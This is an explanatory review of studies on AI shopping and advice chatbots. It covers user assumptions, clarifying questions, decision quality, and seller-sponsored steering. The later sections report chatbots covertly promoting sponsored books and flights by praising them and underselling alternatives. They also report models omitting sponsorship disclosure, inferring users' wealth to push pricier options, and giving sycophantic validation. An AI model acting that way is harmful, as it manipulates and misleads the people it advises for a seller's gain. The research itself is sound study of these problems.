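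### Getting the model to state its assumptions

One way to find out what a model assumes about a user is to ask it. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) prompted models for the three most likely descriptions of the person who wrote a message, with a probability for each. They also had the models score the person from 0 to 1 on nine questions, such as whether the person wanted information, emotional support or validation (being told that they were right).

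Most of the messages asked for personal advice or contained a possible mistake, because the researchers were studying sycophancy, models' tendency to tell people what they want to hear. For the advice messages, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' descriptions. For posts asking whether the writer was in the wrong, the phrase appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's answers and 27% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

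The models' descriptions of users were plausible but far from certain. Human raters saw the descriptions a model ranked first, fifth and tenth most likely for a user, and picked the best. They picked the top-ranked description more than 40% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, but the difference was statistically significant only for GPT-4o and Gemini.

People seem to want something different from an AI than from a person. A survey asked about questions that implicitly sought reassurance. In 94% of answers, participants said that someone who asked a person such a question mainly wanted comfort or encouragement. When participants imagined asking an AI the same question, they said in 58% of answers that they would mainly expect comfort or encouragement. The survey worded its own question differently for the two groups, so the AI may not account for the whole gap. In a further test, people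 who read messages labelled as addressed to an AI also expected more information and practical help than those who read the same messages without the label.

The models' scores were closer to what people expect from each other. An adviser that makes the same assumption could take "B is worth the extra, isn't it?" as a request for agreement when the buyer wants the calculation. But 58% is still a majority, so it would also be wrong to assume that nobody wants reassurance.

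Cheng and colleagues also found that the assumptions affect the answers. When they strengthened a Llama model's internal signal associated with "this user wants emotional support", its replies became more validating, and weakening the signal had the opposite effect. That doesn't prove that the assumptions a model states are the ones it used. Stating them can also change the answer, and in some cases the models became more sycophantic after scoring the user.

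An adviser could show the buyer its assumptions. Cheng and colleagues suggest a panel where users could see and correct them, but did not test one. A buyer could easily correct "you care more about price than noise", but a label such as "seeking validation" might just offend them.

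## Do clarifying questions make people check the answer less?

An adviser can ask the buyer about a gap instead of filling it with an unstated assumption. But the question may change how carefully the buyer reads the answer. It could get the buyer thinking about the decision or reassure them that the adviser has taken everything into account.

Zheng and colleagues tested this most directly, in an online experiment with 180 people. Half got two clarifying questions before each answer, and half got none. Each person faced three everyday decisions from a set of six: earbuds, a smart lock, a car, a flat in Chicago, a night in New York and a group dinner. One of the three answers was sound, and each of the other two broke one hard constraint.

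### A smart lock that arrives too late

In the smart-lock scenario, the participant first read a brief with three requirements: the lock had to come with a keypad, be installed within a week, and let a neighbour in for eleven daily visits to feed the cat. The brief stayed on screen throughout.

The participant then sent a prewritten request. In the group with questions, the adviser might ask whether they would rather fit the lock themselves and be responsible if the door sticks, or pay someone to fit it. Suppose the participant chose to fit it. The answer had one paragraph each on the lock, the installation and the neighbour's access. The installation paragraph recommended fitting it yourself for $0, as the participant wanted, and then mentioned that the mounting bracket takes two weeks to arrive.

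Every fact in that paragraph agreed with its source. To catch the flaw, the participant only had to notice that two weeks exceeded the one-week deadline in the brief. The researchers chose to break a constraint rather than insert a factual error because, in a pilot with 21 people, six spotted a broken constraint and only one spotted a factual error.

The adviser asked about two of the three matters in each scenario, so a flaw could be in a matter it had asked about or in the third one. For example, if it hadn't asked about the neighbour's access, the flaw might be a seven-day entry code for eleven days of visits. The researchers rotated the flaws so that each appeared equally often in matters the adviser had asked about and matters it hadn't, so a difference between the two can't come from some flaws being more obvious.

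### What changed after two questions

| | No questions | Two questions | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds | Yes |
| Time deciding what to change | 81 seconds | 60 seconds | Yes |
| Sound answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Flawed answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Flawed answers where the person named the flaw | 38% | 30% | No |
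| Flawed answers where the person later reported noticing it | 50% | 40% | No |
| Answers where the person opened a source | 46% | 37% | No |

People who had answered clarifying questions read the answer faster even when it was sound (53 seconds, against 76 for those who hadn't), so mistakes in the answers don't fully explain the difference in reading time. They were also more likely to accept the answer, by 15 percentage points when it was sound and 13 when it was flawed. This suggests that the questions made people more willing to accept an answer without making them much better or worse at telling sound answers from flawed ones.

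The increase was concentrated in the matters the adviser had asked about. People who got questions accepted 60% of answers with a flaw in one of those matters, and named the flaw 23% of the time. When the flaw was elsewhere, they accepted 43% of answers and named the flaw 37% of the time.

That 37% is almost the same as the 38% among people who got no questions. So although people seem to have read faster, they seem to have missed more flaws only in the matters the adviser had raised. The researchers didn't test this comparison, and it rests on only 90 answers.

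The difference between 52% and 39% also overstates how much the questions hid the flaws, because people could reject a flawed answer for some other reason. Zheng and colleagues recorded which paragraphs people wanted to change. People left the flawed paragraph alone 66% of the time after questions and 57% without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Several of the significant results were fairly close to the usual cut-off for significance, so a replication would be valuable.

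People who got questions felt that the adviser understood their requirements better (5.4 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale), were more satisfied, and felt less need to double-check. Their general trust in the adviser was not significantly different, although 81% agreed that the questions had made them trust the answer more. A company that monitored only trust scores would have missed the change in behaviour.

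At the end, the researchers explained each flaw and asked participants whether they had noticed it at the time. In 24% of the cases where people said yes, they had left the flawed paragraph unchanged. Some may have decided that a late bracket didn't matter, and others may have missed the flaw but believed they had noticed it once they heard the explanation.

### Why a question might reassure people

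One explanation comes from the study of ordinary conversation. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes grounding, the process by which two people make sure they have understood each other. The listener has to give some sign of understanding, such as a nod, an "uh huh" or a fitting reply. The pair move on once both believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". They stop there to keep their joint effort as low as possible.

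How much evidence people want that they have understood each other depends on what they are doing. Clark and Brennan report that callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number to the operator more than 70% of the time, since one wrong digit would connect them to the wrong person. Two people can also have different standards. A five-year-old may think he understands how to play a game while his father still has doubts and keeps testing him.

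Chatbots have traditionally asked few clarifying questions. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, a 2025 analysis of real chat logs, found that people were three times as likely as language models to clarify something and sixteen times as likely to make a follow-up request.

When the adviser asks about installation and then recommends fitting the lock yourself, its answer is good evidence that it registered the preference, but not that it checked the delivery date. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people still treat the whole matter as settled and so see little point in going back to it. This would explain why people felt less need to double-check, and why the extra acceptance was concentrated in the matters the adviser had raised.

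The second explanation is that the answers suited people better when the adviser asked questions. The researchers prepared two versions of each paragraph, one for each preference. When the adviser asked, the participant got the version they had chosen. When it didn't, the computer picked one at random, which would match the participant's preference half the time. An answer therefore matched all three preferences about one time in two after questions, but only one time in eight without them.

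People who weren't asked clarifying questions had more to object to. They requested a change as a matter of taste in 19% of cases, compared with 11% of cases among people who were asked. People who see their own choice reflected in a paragraph may also skim the rest of it.

*Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models* (2024) provides separate evidence that fit matters. People answered an AI's questions, then compared a document that used their answers with one that didn't. With GPT-4, they strongly preferred the one that used their answers, even after a chance to refine both. With GPT-3.5 and Gemini, refining removed most or all of the difference. Everyone had answered the questions before seeing either document, so the preference can't have come just from being asked.

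Familiarity is a third possibility. Someone who has already weighed fitting a lock against paying for it will read a paragraph about it faster. This could account for much of the time saved, and it would be harmless. Familiarity is a weaker explanation for why people accepted more flaws in the matters they had just thought about, unless they were only looking for the option they had picked.

The experiment can't separate these explanations, because whenever the adviser asked about a matter, the topic was also familiar and the answer fitted the participant's choice. Two more groups would help. The first would get answers that fitted their preferences without the adviser asking anything, for example from a profile they had filled in a week earlier. The second would answer the adviser's questions and then get randomly chosen options. If the first group also missed the late bracket, fit would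 be the more likely cause. If the second group missed it, the more likely cause would be the exchange itself.

### What the experiment leaves open

None of the participants would have to use the lock. They earned £3 plus a 20p bonus that the researchers described as a reward for careful answers. Earlier work cited by Zheng and colleagues suggests that people rely less on wrong advice when checking it is more worthwhile, so buyers spending their own money might be more careful. Those buyers would also know their own deadline, whereas the participants had just read about someone else's.

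However, the researchers told participants to evaluate each answer against a list of requirements, and kept that list beside the answer on the screen. Most buyers don't get such an instruction or list.

The experiment also didn't test comprehension. Nobody asked participants what the recommendation depended on, or whether the two-week bracket would be acceptable if the deadline were three weeks away. People who checked less may not have understood less, since each question spelled out a benefit and a drawback of both options, and answering it may have taught them something about the trade-off. But participants who got questions reported having fewer requirements and preferences to keep track of, although their briefs were identical to the other group's. The questions may have organised the decision for them, or these participants may have stopped thinking about parts of it.

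### Do good questions lead to closer reading?

Research on web search seems at first to suggest the opposite. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues had 89 people look up topics such as the city of Bellevue, Washington. Some saw no clarifying questions, while others saw good, middling and poor ones in varying order. A good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", while a poor one asked what they would like to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York.

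People read more closely when an earlier question had been good, apparently because a poor question puts them off what follows. They spent 31 seconds on a page of results when the current question and the one before it were both good, but 18 seconds when a good question followed a poor one.

But people who saw no questions spent 47 seconds on a page, longer than people who saw any of the nine combinations of questions. That result agrees with the lock experiment, though the comparison is weak. Only four of the nine differences were significant, and people who saw questions generally ran more searches and spent longer on the whole task, so they may just have spread their attention over more pages.

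Good questions made people more efficient. When the search engine showed only good questions, people found about 2.0 relevant pages a minute, compared with 1.7 without questions and 1.2 to 1.4 when it showed a question every time. They were also most satisfied with only good questions, giving a rating of 3.65 out of 5, compared with 3.33 without questions and 3.00 with only poor ones, though these differences could be chance in such a small study. In another experiment, Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023, *Users Meet Clarifying Questions*) also found that good questions improved performance and satisfaction. Middling and poor ones did harm, so an adviser without a good question may do better to ask nothing.

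Better questions would probably not have prevented the problem with the lock, because participants already rated the questions' usefulness at nearly 8 out of 10, and 91% agreed that they were relevant. A buyer who is asked a poor question can at least see that the adviser may have misunderstood.

A study of health advice shows that questions can lengthen a conversation without making the user more critical. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, asked 130 US adults to discuss a health question of their own with two chatbots, in random order. One was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other was a version of it trained to ask for relevant details. The trained version asked for details in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for the ordinary one.

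People found the version that asked questions more helpful and better tailored to their situation. Their conversations with it were longer, averaging 4.5 turns instead of 3.7, but they used many of those turns to answer its questions. With the ordinary chatbot, they more often asked for details they chose themselves, such as which sleep medicines are not habit-forming. Participants in the lock experiment also took less initiative after clarifying questions, asking for a change or more information in 40% of cases instead of 54%.

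Sayres and colleagues didn't test whether the advice was accurate or whether people checked it. The chatbot that asked questions also showed its answers in a separate column, which may have affected the ratings. When people compared the two chatbots directly, they had no clear preference for which to use next time.

In an earlier round of the same research, the chatbot scattered questions through long answers, and only one person in ten answered any of them directly. One participant took them as "questions for me to ask myself and to think about". A buyer who does that might learn more than one who picks an option and waits, but nobody has compared the two.

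A company can't tell from users' satisfaction whether its clarifying questions are helping. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024), a survey of research on AI search, describes a study of voice search in which clarifying questions improved people's experience even when they didn't improve the results.

### When checking less is a loss

Checking takes time, and a buyer who rechecks everything gets little benefit from having an adviser. If the adviser asks about hours of use, is told "about 200" and recommends air conditioner A, the buyer no longer has to check whether it wrongly assumed 750 hours, so it is sensible to spend less time on that point.

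Whether checking less is sensible overall depends on how often the adviser is wrong. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, two-thirds of the answers had a flaw, probably far more than a good adviser would produce for simple purchases. People who were asked clarifying questions spent about 46 seconds less on each answer, or 77 minutes per hundred answers, and accepted an extra 13% of the flawed ones. The table applies those figures to advisers with different error rates.

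| Share of answers with a flaw | Extra flawed answers accepted per 100 | Time saved for each extra flaw accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.5 | 12 minutes |
| 10% | 1.3 | 1 hour |
| 1% | 0.13 | 10 hours |

These rough figures leave out the time people spent answering the questions, so the real savings are smaller, and they assume that people would catch the same share of flaws if flaws were rarer. But they show why checking less can be reasonable with one adviser and careless with another. If one answer in ten has a flaw, checking less is worthwhile only when a typical mistake causes the buyer less than an hour's trouble. The wrong earbuds might cause less than that if the shop will take them back. A lock that isn't on the door when the neighbour comes to feed the cat would probably cause more, as would a car whose estimated running costs assume a home charger the buyer doesn't have.

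The harm from checking less also depends on whether anyone else will catch the mistake. An adviser can compare a delivery date with a deadline, so a buyer loses little by not checking that if the adviser does it reliably. But the adviser can't discover that the buyer's window is narrower than they said, or that they guessed when asked about hours of use. If being asked makes buyers feel that those matters are settled, nobody will check them.

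## Do people choose better when they shop with an AI adviser?

In most experiments so far, people who use an AI adviser choose about as well as people who use an ordinary search tool, or somewhat worse. They are often faster and more satisfied, but that depends on whether they start with a clear question.

### Comparing cars

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 Americans to imagine running a delivery business and to choose the better of two SUVs, five times. The better SUV was the one with more cargo space for its length, measured with the seats folded down. Some participants used a search engine built on Bing, and the others used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in sentences but couldn't hold a conversation.

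The model usually got the first four comparisons right. The researchers chose the fifth because the model tended to give the Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the seats up, which made the 4Runner look smaller than the other car when it was actually roomier.

| | Search engine | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Right choice, first four comparisons | 92% | 95% |
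| Right choice, 4Runner comparison | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.10 | 4.41 |

The three-point advantage on the first four comparisons could be due to chance. If it is real, the AI tool leads to better choices overall only when fewer than about 6% of comparisons are like the one with the 4Runner.

On that comparison, people chose whichever car the tool favoured. It gave wrong answers to 27 of the 51 people who used it, and all 27 picked the wrong car without checking a figure. Most of them had pasted the researchers' question into the tool. They didn't seem to notice anything wrong, since the AI group rated its results as reliable as the search group rated its own.

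Spatharioti and colleagues measured how well participants chose and how satisfied they were, but not how much they understood. A participant could paste the question into the AI tool and pick the right car without learning the length of either car. The researchers had also told everyone what made a car better, so participants lacked only facts about the cars. A real buyer would first have to work out that cargo space and length mattered.

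Their second experiment tested a way to make errors easier to spot. All 120 participants used a tool built on GPT-3, an older model that reports the probability it assigned to each number it wrote. For some people, the tool highlighted numbers in red if their probability was 50% or less. Others also saw the more probable numbers in green. On the hard comparison, 26% of people without highlighting chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours. The improvement came mostly from people who searched again after seeing red highlighting.

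This was a favourable test because the researchers set up the tool so that only the first search on the hard comparison was likely to return wrong figures, and anyone who searched again would usually get the right ones. In ordinary use, a model may well repeat its mistake.

Highlighting also wouldn't reveal an unstated assumption about the buyer. A model could assign a high probability to a common figure, such as 750 hours, and show it in green to a buyer who runs the air conditioner for only 200 hours.

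The experiments used models available in 2023, and a current adviser that looks up specifications would probably get the 4Runner right. But people still accept wrong answers from newer chatbots. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, such as which country has the most forest per person, and a chatbot that was wrong about half of them. Participants could check anything they liked, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited, but many still relied on wrong answers. Some people checked whatever the chatbot told them and others never did, depending more on their existing trust in chatbots than on the answer itself.

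People who checked with another AI source tended to be more accurate, but those who searched the web did not. The researchers didn't assign the checks, so these results may partly reflect who chose each kind.

Yazan and colleagues also describe two comparisons from 2025 with results similar to those for the easy car choices. In one, people used Google or ChatGPT to try to pick the best of several options. The ChatGPT users visited fewer websites and did no worse. In the other, people did 24 tasks with Bing's chatbot and its search engine. They were more satisfied and felt more successful with the chatbot, but performed no better with it.

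### Looking for a night out

An AI adviser can also make shopping slower and less satisfying. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) asked 362 people in New York and New Jersey to find an event they would like to attend from a catalogue of about 4,000 in New York City. One group had a search box and the usual menus for date and type of event, another had only a chatbot that listed the best matches for each request, and a third had both.

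After choosing, participants said whether they would rather have the ticket or cash, for amounts from $0 to $50. One in 20 then received their choice for one randomly picked amount, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly. The amount at which someone switches to cash shows how much the ticket is worth to them. This measures how good the choice was by the buyer's own standards, but only before they have been to the event.

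| | Menus | Chatbot | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value of the chosen ticket | $27.93 | $24.97 | $30.44 |
| Search time | 2.75 minutes | 3.57 minutes | 2.91 minutes |
| Satisfaction with the event, out of 7 | 5.88 | 5.32 | 6.04 |

People who had only the chatbot took longest and were least satisfied. They valued their tickets less than people who had both the chatbot and the menus, but the $3 difference between them and the menu-only group could be due to chance. Adding a chatbot to the menus made no clear difference to time, satisfaction or how much people valued their tickets.

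The chatbot did the most harm to people who had no particular event in mind, about a third of the sample. In this group, those who used the chatbot valued their tickets about $16 less than those who used menus and $21 less than those who had both tools. People looking for a specific event did about as well with the chatbot, menus or both. However, it was only after the search that participants described what they had been looking for, so the tool they used may have influenced their answers.

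One of Allu and Kagan's two explanations is that people using only the chatbot couldn't see what was available, so they asked for what they already had in mind. They searched an average of 1.1 of the three categories (music, sports, and arts and theatre), compared with 1.9 for people with menus. One person asked for food events, which the catalogue didn't have, as a menu would have shown immediately.

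Typing and waiting took up 37% of the chatbot group's time, compared with 3% of the menu group's, and may have left chatbot users less willing to look through the results. Of the chatbot group, 63% picked one of the first ten events they saw, compared with 49% of the menu group. The researchers didn't randomly assign how widely people searched or how far they looked down the list, so they can't be sure that either habit led to worse choices.

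It made no detectable difference whether the chatbot used a small 2025 model or one of two much newer ones. But that doesn't mean a better model couldn't help, because the same software found the events in every case and the models only worded the replies.

The contrast with the car experiment makes sense because its participants had a complete question to paste in, while someone who wants "something fun" has to work out what to ask. A menu shows such a buyer roughly what is available, and an adviser could do the same by first suggesting a few very different events instead of waiting for a request.

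### Buying clothes with real money

For their working paper *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. Some used ordinary search, and others had help from ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had told to push more expensive products.

People with AI help spent more than people using ordinary search, especially with the version that pushed more expensive products, but Amazon customers rated the clothes they bought no higher. They also trusted the tool less and found the task harder. Zac and Gal think one reason for the extra spending is that Amazon's search favours best sellers while chatbots favour well-known brands. If so, the chatbots were filling a gap, since a buyer who asks for a black T-shirt hasn't said whether the brand matters.

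Ratings are a weak measure of how well someone chose, because they reflect what other customers thought of a shirt, not whether it fits this buyer or suits their purpose. Some participants may also have been glad to pay a euro more for a familiar brand.

### What gets lost between the user and the model

The best evidence of how conversations with an AI go wrong is a medical trial. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical problems, such as a persistent headache. Participants had to decide what kind of care they needed, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that had led them to that choice. They used either one of three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine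 or a trusted health website.

The models did well when the researchers gave them the full description, but much of that ability didn't reach the participants.

| | Share naming at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model given the full description | 95% |
| Model talking with a participant | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% |

People who used their normal sources were more likely than the AI users to name a relevant condition. The two groups chose the right kind of care about equally often, and most people in both chose the wrong kind.

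The figures show roughly where the conversations failed. On average, the share falls by about 26 percentage points when the model has to get its information from a person, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the person's final answer. So less than half of the total loss occurred before the model mentioned a relevant condition.

Missing information explains part of that earlier loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. In seven of these, the user later mentioned more symptoms, sometimes in response to a question from the model. In the other nine, the user never mentioned any more. The researchers didn't count the questions a good doctor would have asked, so we can't tell how much users and models each contributed to the problem. They point out that doctors interview patients because patients may not know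 which symptoms matter.

The models also made mistakes. When two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The larger loss came afterwards, when people had to decide which suggestions to believe. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only 34% of which were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were relevant, so participants were barely better than the models at picking out the right ones. Fuller descriptions might have helped here too, by leaving the models fewer possibilities to suggest.

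An adviser that asks better questions may solve only part of the problem, because the buyer still has to understand the advice well enough to use it. Asking about hours of use won't help a buyer who then gets three suggestions and doesn't know how to choose between them.

The trial measured how well people chose and, to some extent, how well they understood their decision, since they had to name the conditions behind it. But nobody asked them how the decision would change if, for example, the headache had come on suddenly.

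Bean and colleagues also repeated the trial with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, and struggled with different scenarios than real people did. This is a good reason to be cautious about the simulated buyers in tests such as CoShop.

### Correcting what people believe

Some buyers start with a false belief, which an adviser can try to correct. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with ten common financial misconceptions from −100 to 100. Typical misconceptions were that past performance reliably predicts the market and that there is little need to spread investments. Each person then discussed the misconception they held most strongly with GPT-4o, which the researchers had given finance professors' explanations of why that belief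 was wrong.

In the first study, agreement with the misconception fell by about 30 points more than agreement with a neutral statement that people had also discussed with a chatbot. On average, people ended up unsure about the misconception instead of rejecting it. The change was still there ten days later among those who took part in a follow-up.

The second study compared a chatbot told to correct the misconception with one told only to discuss it. The correcting version lowered agreement by 49 points more than an unrelated task did. The discussion-only version made no difference on average, but agreement rose by at least five points for 27.6% of the people who used it, compared with 10.8% of those who did the unrelated task. The chatbot may have reinforced the misconception for some of the people whose agreement rose, because GPT-4o's answers sometimes supported the misconceptions when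 the researchers asked for its view.

Ross and colleagues conclude that a chatbot has to be told to correct people, but their comparison wasn't entirely fair. Only the correcting version held a conversation of several turns, so the extra discussion may explain part of its success. The researchers also dropped about a quarter of the correcting group, partly for sending too few relevant messages, but only 1% of the other group. The people who remained in the correcting group may have been more engaged and easier to persuade.

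In the third study, the chatbot's explanations either matched people's self-reported level of financial knowledge or were well above or below it. Explanations that were too simple corrected beliefs by 29 points less than matched ones, and people found them less convincing. Explanations above their level worked about as well as matched ones. An adviser that silently assumes a buyer can't handle numbers could therefore leave out useful information and lose the buyer's trust.

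These studies come closer to measuring comprehension than the car and ticket experiments, because they track what people believe about how something works. But a lower agreement score shows only that the chatbot was persuasive, and it counts as an improvement because the chatbot happened to be right. Someone who stops believing that last year's best fund will win again may still not know how to compare two funds. The studies could have tested this by asking participants which of two funds with different fees would leave them with more money after ten years.

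Other research suggests that people who learn from an AI's summary understand the subject less well than people who search the web. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* describes experiments that began with 1,104 people who imagined that a friend wanted their advice, as Tom's sister wanted his about air conditioners. The researchers' explanation is that people learn by gathering and combining sources, and a summary saves them that effort. In PsyPost's *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, one of the researchers recommends AI for quick factual questions, but not as the only source for someone who wants deep knowledge they can apply elsewhere.

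### Advice that people like but don't follow

People can think highly of an AI's advice without changing what they do. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and some didn't discuss it with anyone. The study had 572 participants, including those who gave the advice.

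People rated ChatGPT as considerably more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But they pledged an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after talking to nobody, and these differences could be due to chance. ChatGPT may still have had a modest effect, because the statistical evidence that it made no difference compared with no advice was weak.

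Much of the advice agreed with what people already thought. ChatGPT affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, and human advisers did so in 47%. When advisers suggested an amount, the average was £36.70 for ChatGPT and £35.90 for human advisers. But when the researchers put the decision to ChatGPT directly, 20 times, it gave the full £97 to charity every time, so in conversation it had adapted to the person it was advising.

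Adapting may be right for a personal decision like this one, but it would be less useful to a buyer who wanted to hear what they had overlooked. Maier and colleagues measured how people felt about the advice (a kind of satisfaction) and what they did afterwards. They couldn't measure choice quality because there was no correct amount, and they didn't test comprehension.

### What real purchases can show

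Experiments put people in artificial situations, so records of real shopping would be a useful check. Tannenbaum reviewed 317 recorded chats from the database of a company that helps brands become more visible in AI answers, and found 67 in which someone wanted help with a purchase. More than half of those were about places to stay. The assistant suggested products, sellers or places to book in 52 of the 67.

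The buyer sent another message about the same purchase in only 18 cases. Some asked about prices or cancellation terms, and one rejected the suggested places to stay because of their cost and distance. Nobody reported buying anything, deciding to buy, or giving up on the purchase.

Some people may still have bought something, because most have no reason to go back and tell a chatbot that they booked the hotel. Such records can show what an assistant recommends and which gaps buyers notice and correct, but not whether buyers chose well, were satisfied or understood the choice, or what they would have done without the advice. These records are also old, from 2023 to 2025, and a single AI assistant labelled them without an independent check.

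*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) covers seven randomised field experiments on one of the world's largest international shopping sites, with sales as the main result. You can't tell from sales alone whether people chose better, because sales can rise when buyers find better products or when they buy things they didn't need.

*Pocket Expert or Placebo?* (DuBois and Guzman, 2026), a small trial planned for September 2026, compares buyers' choices with those of experts. It aimed to recruit 100 people to choose among second-hand listings for a games console, a laptop and a monitor on a made-up website. Each person would make nine choices from five listings, some with warning signs such as an implausible discount or an insecure way to pay. Half the participants could use any AI assistant they liked, and the other half would get no help. The trial's registry entry, last updated in August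 2026, gives no results.

The planned trial would measure how closely buyers' choices match those of ten hired scam experts, how confident the buyers are, and how long they take. This could show whether AI help makes people better at avoiding scams or only more confident, but the trial doesn't test comprehension. Because the comparison group can't use a search engine, a good result would show that an AI assistant is better than no help, but not that it is better than the searching people already do.

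## What changes when the adviser serves a seller?

Most of the advisers in these experiments earned nothing from the buyer's choice. An adviser that belongs to a shop or carries advertising may earn more from some products than others, and it can favor those products without saying anything false.

Suppose a shop makes $20 on air conditioner A and $60 on B. Tom's sister, who would save $90 with A, asks the shop's adviser for a good bedroom unit. The adviser could steer her towards B in several ways:

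- It could first ask how much she cares about low electricity bills. The tent experiment suggests that the question alone would make her care more.
- It could assume that she will run the unit for 750 hours a year, or that she can easily afford another $150.
- It could mention that B draws a quarter less power, but not that it costs more.
- It could show her B beside a $700 model and leave A out.

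Each of these works because she left something out. If she had given her hours and electricity price and asked for the lowest total cost, the adviser would have had to ignore what she said to recommend B.

### Choosing an e-book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how well such steering works. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the US to pick a book, which they expected to receive afterwards, from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used a search engine and others talked to one of five leading models of the time, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so about 20% of people would have picked one by chance.

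| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with instructions to hide the persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

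The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were promoted, averaged across everyone. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22.3% of people noticed any bias when the chatbot promoted books without a label, though those who did usually named the right books. The share who noticed was 14.6% when the chatbot hid its persuasion.

The neutral chatbot sold about as many sponsored books as the search engine, so talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised those sales, and the effect was about the same with all five models.

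The labels may have helped a little. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% in the share of people choosing a sponsored book could be due to chance, but a rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests the true drop could also be as large as about 12 points. The two groups also came from separate studies a few weeks apart. Even with both a warning and labels, more than half of people chose a sponsored book.

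People rated their experience higher with any of the chatbots than with the search engine, but they were no more confident that the book suited them. The researchers also offered everyone a dollar in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups, and Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots produced real conviction. The result could also mean that most people valued their book at less than a dollar, however they had shopped, and so had little reason to resist a suggestion. Sponsored books were also as good as the others on average, so people probably lost little by following the chatbot.

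A chatbot can steer buyers even when the option it promotes is clearly worse. In Greubel, Guhling and Herweg's *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (2026), people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Telling people that the chatbot was a bank's, and disclosing the bank's interest, did not weaken its influence. Human advisers with a financial incentive to persuade were less persuasive than the chatbot.

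### Underselling the alternatives

Salvi and colleagues let the persuading models choose their own methods, then compared how they described sponsored and other books. The models praised almost every sponsored book enthusiastically and often linked it to the reader's stated tastes. They rarely invented claims. They added caveats to the other books, or described them so flatly that the reader had little reason to want them. When the chatbot promoted books without labels, it wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about a non-sponsored one.

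Caveats and flat descriptions of the alternatives predicted a sponsored choice better than praise did. This is only a correlation, and the effect of praise is hard to measure because nearly every sponsored book got it. The result does fit with how few people noticed. A reader may discount a glowing review, but a flat description of a good book is close to a silent omission, because the reader would have to know the book already to see what the chatbot had left out.

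### Guessing what the buyer can afford

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants whose owner earned commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged the models to favour those airlines but did not require it. Each model recommended either a cheap flight or an otherwise equal sponsored one at nearly twice the price. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time.

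The models also inferred how wealthy the traveller was. On average, they recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time when details in the request suggested a privileged occupation, and 49% when they suggested a disadvantaged one. Gemini 3 Pro's rates were 74% and 27%, while Claude 4.5 Opus's were nearly the same for both groups. A wealthy traveller may care less about price but still has no reason to pay double for an equal flight. The traveller would not see that an assumption about their wealth had influenced the recommendation.

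The models rarely gave false information about the flights, but they often left out that a recommendation was sponsored. GPT-5.1 omitted this in 89% of cases and Claude 4.5 Opus in 98%.

Buyers can defend themselves by first asking for a neutral comparison table. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the flight test with twelve models, ten of them open. When the user did this, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% with the open models and from 53% to zero with the two from OpenAI. The table puts both prices side by side, which is enough when price is the main difference. It would help Tom's sister less, because the adviser could still leave a unit out of the table, and any running costs it listed would still depend on the assumed hours.

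### Steering towards dearer clothes

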